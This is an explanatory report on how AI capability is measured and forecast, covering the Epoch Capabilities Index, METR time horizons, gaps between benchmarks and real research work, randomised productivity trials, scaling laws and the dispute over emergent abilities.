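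Gaps of two or three points can be uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The overlap doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because some errors, such as a wrong estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, can move both scores in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method for the index that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets Epoch compare models directly. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to the possible values of each unknown quantity, so it can give the probability that one AI model is better than another.

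### Is there one general ability?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do, but they used one for simplicity and to see how well it would work. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the number fits the scores used to estimate it, so it would probably predict new results less accurately. The share of variation explained also depends on which models and tests researchers include. In Krakauer's preliminary analysis, it fell sharply once reasoning models arrived.

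Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Models therefore also differ in how good they are at programming relative to work with images, partly along developer lines. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic has optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind has done the reverse.

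Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for individual fields, which show these uneven profiles directly. In its example, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The model performs on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 160, but does less well in other subjects. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have considerably different strengths.

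A strong common factor doesn't show that models have one general ability. If we gave vocabulary and arithmetic tests to children aged 6 to 16, the scores would be closely related, mainly because older children do better on both. Among children of the same age, the relationship would be weaker. Language models' scores on different benchmarks could similarly be related because larger models do better on most of them.

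Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers from the social sciences have looked for common factors in benchmark scores without accounting for model size. The dominant factor they find appears to be largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists account for size through scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models grow, but some of them derive capabilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. Their estimates then pick up quirks of the particular tests and predict results on other tests less well.

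Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In it, an AI model's size influences several separate abilities, and these abilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. Size can then explain much of the difference between a large model and a small one that differ on every test, while a separate ability can explain why two models of the same size differ mainly on tests of logic.

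Kearns tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard subtasks, using scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of language model results. The dominant factor disappeared, and the structured model fitted the data better than the usual factor model by measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. This is good evidence that at least some of the apparent general ability comes from differences in size. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, whose developers often don't publish model sizes and also improve performance in other ways, such as training models to reason at length.

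Someone who only wants to predict scores may not need to know why the common factor exists. If each new model is better than the last at nearly everything, one number will summarise progress well. But a developer could train a model heavily on programming and neglect other subjects, and its programming results would then be a poor guide to its performance in them. The index also covers only the subjects that benchmarks test, so a higher score is not evidence of abilities that none of them measure.

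### Are equal steps equal gains?

Measuring how fast models improve requires a capability scale with equal steps, though ranking them does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the assessment's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index.

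One objection is that test results can only rank models, and that the formula determines the size of the steps between them. If three successive models score 50%, 80% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic formula places them 0, 1.4 and 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the two steps are about equal. But if every capability and difficulty *x* is replaced with e<sup>*x*</sup>, and the formula is rewritten to predict the same scores, the models' capabilities become 1, 4 and 19 times the benchmark's difficulty, and the second step is five times as large as the first.

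Both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could support one over the other. The same is true of any transformation that keeps the models and benchmarks in order, as long as the formula changes with it. Progress that looks steady on one scale can therefore accelerate rapidly on another, which is why the ECI and METR's time horizon can look so different on a chart. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, adding one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so a straight line on their scale becomes exponential growth in hours.

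A step of a given size on the logistic scale multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the step starts. GPT-5 nano scored 8%, which corresponds to odds of 0.087 to 1. GPT-5 mini, about three points higher on the scale, scored 19%, which corresponds to odds of 0.235 to 1, or 2.7 times as high. If the formula is right, another three points should multiply the odds by 2.7 again and produce a score of about 39%. Results from later models can be used to test this prediction.

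This reply explains what the scale measures, but it doesn't show that equal steps are equally valuable. A hospital that needs a 99% success rate may hardly care if a model improves from 50% to 80%, while a mathematician who can check every proof may care most about the first rare successes. The choice between equal differences on one scale and equal ratios on the other is still a convention.

Some claims about acceleration depend less on the choice of scale. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, the models released just before and just after have similar scores. A smooth change of scale therefore stretches or shrinks the gains on both sides by nearly the same factor, and the doubling remains visible. Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. But that estimate compares two years on either side of the date, and METR's comparison also covers long periods.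 The later models have much higher scores, so the choice of scale could affect both results.

A change in the mix of benchmarks could also look like acceleration. After the first reasoning models appeared, benchmark builders might have created more tests of mathematics and programming, where these models are strong. The index would then give these subjects more weight just as the models were improving at them. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers and developers have worked to improve their models. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

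Published scores suggest that the order of models is more stable than the distances between them. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, o1-mini, o1 and o3 have capabilities of 2.16, 2.28 and 2.51, so the second step is about twice as large as the first. On the ECI they score 136.6, 142.7 and 147.1, so the first step is larger. The comparison is imperfect because the paper tested the models at high reasoning effort, Epoch has since added data, and o1-mini's ECI interval is wide, from 133.0 to 138.0. Still, a claim about the relative size of two steps needs to hold across reasonable choices of data and scale.

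### What the score predicts outside its own tests

METR's time horizons provide a check on capability scores because they come from a separate set of tasks. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them, and tested it on the others. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their conversion is

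time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 *C*<sub>*m*</sub> − 4.58)

The predicted time horizons are about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own estimates. But they are sensitive to small errors in the capability estimate, since a difference of 0.1 changes the horizon by about 45%.

The combined score usually predicted a model's METR time horizon better than a single benchmark did. Ho and colleagues had enough data to test 18 benchmarks individually, and the median one accounted for 62% of the variation in horizons. SWE-bench Verified gave less accurate predictions than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though METR's tasks are also largely software work. FrontierMath accounted for 97% of the variation, but with only about ten models.

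The 85% is less impressive than it looks. Newer models tend to have both higher capability scores and longer horizons, so even a model's release date would predict its horizon to some extent. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released at about the same time has the longest horizon.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses the successes and failures of AI models to predict how long a task would take a person. It applies item response theory to individual tasks, so each task has its own difficulty and slope. It then converts difficulty into hours using the 170 tasks in METR's first suite, which already have human times. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, and this relationship accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

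If a task takes people 10 minutes, the method predicts that a task three units harder will take them 10 × 2.26<sup>3</sup>, or about 115 minutes. Liu and colleagues used this to estimate how long people would take on tasks from four other benchmarks, which cover software repairs, machine learning competitions, cybersecurity challenges and work from 44 occupations. They report that the predictions agree well with the rough time categories that people had assigned to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. They describe this as independent validation, although they used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours and included METR's results in their data.

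The straight-line conversion is doubtful for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found almost equally hard for AI. In that range, a small error in estimated difficulty could produce a large error in the predicted human time. The method could also fail on tasks that are hard for AI for reasons that don't slow people down. If a person can solve a visual puzzle in two minutes but most models misread the picture, BRIDGE would predict a human time much longer than two minutes.

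The method also cannot measure tasks far beyond current models. Liu and colleagues excluded cybersecurity challenges that no model had solved, because a task's difficulty can't be estimated reliably if every model fails it. Their method can reduce the need to time people on new benchmarks, but it still requires models that succeed on some of the tasks.

METR's November 2026 update includes both time horizons and an index called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe MCI's modelling method separately from their checks on time horizons, in a report on capabilities relevant to AI research and development. Researchers can in principle calculate a latent score without timing people on every task, which is useful when the tasks take weeks. But like a time horizon, a latent score needs tasks that some of the best models fail.

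High scores may still be a poor guide to how well AI performs inside companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that using ECI scores to extend METR's time horizons greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. His evidence comes from how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours should complete more than half of such tasks if they resemble those in METR's suite.

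## Whether test results carry over to real work

Whether METR's results carry over to research tasks like OpenAI's is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds in real work. External validity depends on the kind of work, and results can differ greatly between fields. METR (2026) reported in January that its method gave fairly similar time horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models process images poorly. Even within software, human effort doesn't always predict a model's success. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, although the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs.

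### How test tasks differ from jobs

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones, several of which Witkin quotes in his critique. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks, and that it may be unclear what needs doing. The main differences are these:

| In a typical test | In a typical job |
|---|---|
| A program scores the result. | People judge the result and may disagree about it. |
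| The instructions are complete. | Part of the work is finding out what the task is, and the goal may change on the way. |
| The files supplied contain everything the task requires. | The work depends on the history of a project and on other tasks. |
| The model works alone. | The work involves colleagues, customers or competitors. |
| Mistakes cost little. | One mistake can ruin the result or do damage. |

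Automatic scoring limits which tasks a suite can include. A program can check whether code runs faster but not whether a research question was worth asking, so builders tend to leave out tasks that depend on such judgments. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring makes their tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments.

A person and a model usually start a test with the same information. In a job, the employee may have worked on the project for years, while the model has only the information that someone has written down or thinks to give it. A test that gives both the same information doesn't measure the advantage the employee gets from knowing the project.

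Whether mistakes can be undone can change a model's success rate a lot, even if the model is equally skilled on the test and on the job. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model makes a mistake on 5% of them. In a test where it can notice and undo four out of five mistakes, 1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes the task 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). In a job where every mistake is final, the same model succeeds 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>).

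Kwa and colleagues checked the effect of such differences within their own suite, using the messiness ratings described earlier. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves. Even the messiest tasks were much tidier than many jobs, so this is only moderate evidence about work outside the suite.

According to METR, benchmark builders mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Their suites therefore contain few tasks that will stay out of reach for a decade, but real jobs may include such tasks. Scores could then rise faster than the share of a job that models can do.

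### Records of agents at work

Companies can count how often the agents they use succeed at tasks people need done. OpenAI published such a record in September 2026. An AI agent classified each task as a success or failure and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

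The November 2026 update estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Results vary more between kinds of work, where OpenAI calls them jagged, than between task lengths. The table also uses figures from two press reports, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

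| Kind of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

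Some of these categories are much broader than others and may overlap. Still, they show why one success rate can't describe how well agents do in "research". The agents would succeed on about 68% of tasks in a job that is 80% monitoring and 20% inference code, but only about 36% if those proportions were reversed.

The same arithmetic makes the rise since March harder to interpret. If researchers had moved from the second mix of tasks to the first, the success rate would have nearly doubled without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. But in September OpenAI said researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which could have made the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

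Leaving out uncertain outcomes also repeats one of the weaknesses of tests. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 37 clearly succeed, 43 clearly fail and 20 have no clear outcome. The published success rate would be 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be from 37% to 57%. The uncertain tasks are probably those that depend most on judgment. TechRadar adds that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

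Agents with a low rate of independent success can still be useful. An agent that fails three times out of four can save time if each failure is easy to spot and does little harm. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. The poll is small and its respondents work for the company that makes the model, but it measures whether people find the model useful to work with, which the success rate does not.

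Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it can show how far Google's internal results fall below benchmark results, but not whether the gap is growing. Both records come from AI research companies, whose staff know these tools unusually well, so neither record provides much evidence about law, medicine or teaching.

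### Passing the tests and passing review

Having experts review work that passed automated tests shows how much automatic scoring misses. METR did this in March 2026 with solutions to SWE-bench tasks. According to *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, software project maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the tests because of poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

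METR had found a larger gap in 2025, when it gave an AI agent a small set of real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. The sample was small and the agent dates from early 2025, so the result is better evidence that tests are a weak standard than of how current agents perform.

If a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks but maintainers would reject half of those solutions, it produces acceptable code on 40%. The model might still be able to do better. A human developer whose code is rejected usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, and many conventions are easy to follow once explained. To find out how much of the gap is due to a lack of ability, a tester would have to give the model the conventions and comments a new colleague would receive.

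### Randomised trials

Records and reviews show what AI produces, but not whether people get more done with it. People might use AI mainly for tasks that would have gone well anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning AI access at random, either to people or to tasks.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. An assistant had less to offer these developers because it lacked their knowledge of the projects. The result is also a reason to be cautious about surveys, since the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

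In a February 2026 follow-up, METR came to a different conclusion, that newer models probably do speed developers up materially. But it also reported that the design of the trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. Suppose AI would halve the time for 50 of a developer's 100 one-hour tasks and make no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer keeps 40 of the 50 faster tasks out of the study, the measured saving falls to 8%.

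Many developers also now run several agents at once. A developer might finish four one-hour tasks in the same hour, so the time per task no longer measures how much a developer gets done. The two results therefore don't give a reliable figure for the improvement between 2025 and 2026, though together they indicate that the effect of AI has become more favourable. METR is looking at other methods, such as analysing records of what coding agents did.

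Language models had done well on written biology tests, which raised fears that they could give beginners practical laboratory skills. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of procedures used in virus research, either with language models or with the internet alone. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core series of procedures, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

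Only about four or five people per group finished, so this comparison was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. Results on the separate procedures were slightly more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, for instance, 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much current models would help.

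Both trials show that a model can score high on tests without producing the expected benefit. But they measure people and AI together, so their results also depend on how well people use the tools and can't show how much a benchmark overstates what a model can do alone.

### Tasks that need judgment

In one judgment task from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

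The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This improvement is compatible with the models' failure to produce anything useful if the bar means acceptable work and METR's staff would use only very good work. An average rating can also rise for a long time before any design is good enough to use.

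Tests of judgment measure a model against other people's opinions, a weakness that automatically scored tests largely avoid. In September, METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. If a test compares a model's ratings with people's, a model that notices a flaw the raters overlooked loses points. Results on the evaluation-design task similarly depend on what METR's researchers find useful. Using several independent judges would help show how much of a low score reflects a lack of ability.

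Progress may be slower on tasks that need judgment. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training and works best when a program can check those results. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may be ill-defined or take months to confirm. Models may therefore improve fastest on the work that tests can measure. But skills from coding could carry over to tasks that need judgment, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

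### Naam's comparison

Naam tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real internal tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the one OpenAI reports because he adjusted for failures that may have come from ambiguous or unsolvable tasks or from faulty tools.

Naam estimates the models' METR benchmark horizons from their ECI scores. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as their horizons on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about 9 and 6 hours. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

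Part of the gap comes from measuring task times differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and in its own small comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the code. If OpenAI's times refer to employees who know the project, a nine-hour METR task may correspond to a task of half an hour to two hours at OpenAI. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam mentions this difference, puts it at up to tenfold and points out that the gap is larger than that, but he doesn't divide the gap by it. Only what remains after dividing counts against the benchmark's claim about ability.

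He also compares an extrapolated horizon with a measured one. According to Naam, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the figure for OpenAI. This comparison understates the gap, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, but it doesn't rely on the ECI conversion. If the conversion is off by five points, the ratio is wrong by a factor of two.

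Using the 80% horizon makes the comparison very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes on METR's curve. If 15% of its attempts failed regardless of task length, because the instructions were unclear, a tool broke or a reviewer disliked the style, its 50% horizon would fall to about 2 hours 40 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall to 10 minutes. If more than 20% of attempts failed this way, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, so his result depends heavily on how many he removes.

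Errors in judging success have a similar effect. If OpenAI's classifier misjudged one in ten successes and one in ten failures, an agent would have to succeed 87.5% of the time to score 80%. With a typical slope, this would make the 80% horizon look about half as long as it is, while the 50% horizon would stay the same.

The gap is real despite these objections. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and much of the 33-fold ratio may come from how Naam measures it.

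### A constant gap or a widening one

For forecasts, the growth of the gap matters more than its size. If real horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they are about five doublings behind. If both double every four months, AI would reach any given horizon in real work about 20 months later than on the benchmark, but the rate of progress would be the same. If real horizons double only every eight months while benchmark horizons still double every four, the 33-fold gap grows to 66-fold after eight months and 264-fold after two years.

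Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up for a constant gap, since even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. His case against the forecasts therefore depends on his claim that the gap is widening. He bases that claim on OpenAI's data from June to October, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The middle of the two-to-four-hour range, on a scale of doublings, is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is about 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's curve through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

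| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, the time horizon on real work doubled about every five months. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, it would have grown 3.4 times over the same period, and the gap between the two horizons would have widened by a factor of only 1.3. If it doubled every seven months, as in METR's first study, it would have grown 2 times and the gap would have narrowed. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work barely grew, and the gap would have widened by a factor of 2.6 if the benchmark horizon doubled every four months.

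Naam's claim therefore holds at 80% but barely, if at all, at 50%, because agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve, so task length now predicts less well whether an agent will succeed, which fits the large differences between kinds of work in OpenAI's data.

The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the two ranges used here. If the October rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 50% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have been only about a quarter longer. Changes in what researchers delegate could easily shift the rate by four percentage points.

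Other evidence supports a roughly constant gap for work with checkable results. Models improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks in METR's first suite, and the errors in human completion times that ErnestScribbler could test hardly changed the estimated doubling time.

A forecast of when AI can do checkable software work half the time should therefore allow for a delay of months to a few years, but OpenAI's data give little reason to assume a much slower rate of improvement. Forecasts of reliable work without supervision are more doubtful, because performance at the 80% success level on real tasks may be improving much more slowly. For work that depends on judgment, there isn't yet a trend to compare with the benchmarks. To find out, researchers would need to give each new model the same set of real tasks and have the same experts judge the results. This would remove the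 effect of changes in what people delegate, which neither OpenAI's nor Google's records can do.

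## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Even a perfect measure of real work describes only existing models. A developer planning a larger model wants to know what it will be able to do before paying to train it, and anyone who predicts AGI from current results needs the same kind of forecast. Developers commonly train a series of small models, measure how they improve with size, and extend the curve. This predicts a larger model's training loss well, but it predicts which tasks the model can do much less reliably.

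### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model does this. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 on that token, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Researchers report the average over many tokens.

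A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used one, which in common notation is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became, because text is partly unpredictable. The *N* term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the *D* term is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms are power laws, so multiplying *N* or *D* by ten always divides its term by the same factor. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the exponents from small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of larger ones.

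Training takes about 6*ND* elementary calculations. With a fixed amount of computation *C*, a larger model therefore has to learn from less data. If the developer chooses the best balance between the two, the loss above *E* also falls as a power law in computation:

*L* − *E* ∝ *C*<sup>−αβ/(α+β)</sup>

For example, if both exponents were 0.3, the combined exponent would be 0.15, and every hundredfold increase in computation would halve the part of the loss above *E*.

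Estimating these formulas takes care, and the two most influential studies disagreed. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of data, which led developers to train early language models on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details of method that mainly affect small models.

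Lourie and colleagues found that the most important detail is how thoroughly researchers tune the training settings, such as how much each training step changes the model. They estimated a scaling law from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning can therefore make small models look worse than they should, which distorts the scaling law. Even with good tuning, small errors in the law grow when researchers extend it to much larger models.

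### From loss to task success

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark score may depend on a few particular tokens. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from loss to score for five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the question. The test software compares only the listed options, takes the most probable one as the model's answer, and marks it right or wrong.

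Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer because it gives that answer twice the probability, but it gets the question wrong while the small model gets it right. To predict accuracy, researchers also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

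Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training computation. When they used the log probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When they used the right answer's share of the probability among the listed options, that share of questions fell to 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. A whole benchmark's score may still be predictable, because averages over many questions can be steadier than results on single questions.

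The two-step method predicts a model's loss from the amount of computation, then its accuracy from the loss. Researchers fit a curve for each step, and the second curve is usually S-shaped. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Meta used this method for Llama 3, with the loss on the correct answers linking computation to accuracy. Some support for the second step comes from evidence, cited by Lourie and colleagues, that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture.

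The method's weakness is that an error in the first step carries over into the second. Suppose a benchmark's accuracy at a loss of *L* is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(2.0 − *L*)</sup>). If researchers predict a loss of 1.95, they will forecast an accuracy of 62%. If the loss turns out to be 1.90, the accuracy will be 73%, so an error of less than 3% in the predicted loss leads to an error of 11 percentage points in the predicted accuracy.

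The observational method uses existing models instead of training new ones. Researchers collect benchmark scores for models from many developers and reduce them to one or a few latent capability scores, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. They then estimate how these scores rise with training computation and how results on a particular benchmark depend on them. This costs little and covers models much larger than most researchers could afford to train. But the models also differ in their data, design and later training, so these estimates don't isolate the effect of computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that three latent factors accounted for about 95% of the variation across their benchmarks, but only one rose clearly with computation.

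### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers cannot predict some abilities by extending a curve from smaller models. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. Typically, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then their scores rise sharply. The loss, by contrast, follows a smooth curve across more than seven orders of magnitude.

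Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples. On one test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly beat it. Some techniques also worked only for large models. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step began to help at about 100 billion parameters.

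A flat curve does not always mean a permanent limit. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and more computation.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern, because gradual improvement can look like a jump when a model gets credit only for an exactly correct answer. On the six tasks they checked, the loss on the correct answers was improving even among small models that still scored near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and they couldn't tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

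The following year, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that scoring was the main cause. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets all *n* tokens of an answer right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose three successive models have *p* = 50%, 70% and 90%. They will get five-token answers completely right 3%, 17% and 59% of the time, which looks like a sudden rise. But the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

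Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, the jumps disappeared and the models improved gradually. They also added more test questions and found that small models did slightly better than chance even under the strict scoring. This is easy to miss with a short test, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

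They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those rules. But BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and most of its other scoring rules showed no jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

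The explanation is approximate because, as the paper acknowledges, the tokens in an answer aren't really independent. Accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, which is strong evidence that an all-or-nothing score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model.

This doesn't mean we can predict when a model will succeed. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and users often need the whole answer to be right. The Brier score, a graded measure, had removed jumps in the 2023 study. But in later work on multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that it did not restore the relationship between performance and computation. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists didn't think the 2023 paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

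Some abilities may also have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. So not every jump comes from scoring. But the problem was designed to require several layers, so we can't infer much from it about how many jumps on ordinary benchmarks have such a cause.

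Near-zero scores from a series of models don't show that the next one will fail, and only this part of the 2022 claim still stands. Testers can get earlier warning by using the methods in the 2023 reply, which are to give partial credit and to use enough questions to detect rare successes.

### A task with 32 steps

Scoring has a particularly large effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has 32 steps, every step has the same chance of success, and a single failure ends the attempt.

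| Success rate per step | Completes all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 97% | 38% | 20.1 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

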